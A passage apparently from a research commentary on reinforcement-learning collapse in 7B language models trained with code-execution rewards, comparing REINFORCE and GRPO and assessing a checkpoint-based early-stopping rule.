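This differs from self-reward collapse because the reward falls along with accuracy. A sufficiently small step along the exact gradient cannot lower the average reward, so something else must cause the fall, such as overly large steps or overly noisy gradients. Lin instead attributes it to over-optimisation, in which the policy narrows around fragile patterns associated with reward. That doesn't explain why training would keep reinforcing those patterns after they stopped earning reward. Repeating the run with much smaller steps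 and proportionally more of them would help decide between these explanations.

Switching from REINFORCE to GRPO raised the average final accuracy of the 7B chains from 11.8% to 20.7%, but it did not prevent collapse. Under both algorithms, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points from its peak to the end of a typical 20-step run. The GRPO chains ended higher because they kept more of their gains from one run to the next. The GRPO run in *Beyond Binary* also used rewards from executing code but remained stable, so such a collapse is not inevitable.

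A checker makes early stopping easier because the decline is visible in the training reward, so the user needs no separate labelled questions. Lin tested a rule that started each run from the previous run's best checkpoint and gave it three more steps than the previous run had taken to peak. With REINFORCE, this raised the final average for the 7B model from 11.8% to 22.2%. With GRPO, two of three chains of runs improved, but the third collapsed in its last run and brought the average down to 17.0%. The rule set the length of each run in advance, so it could not stop a run sooner when collapse came earlier than expected.
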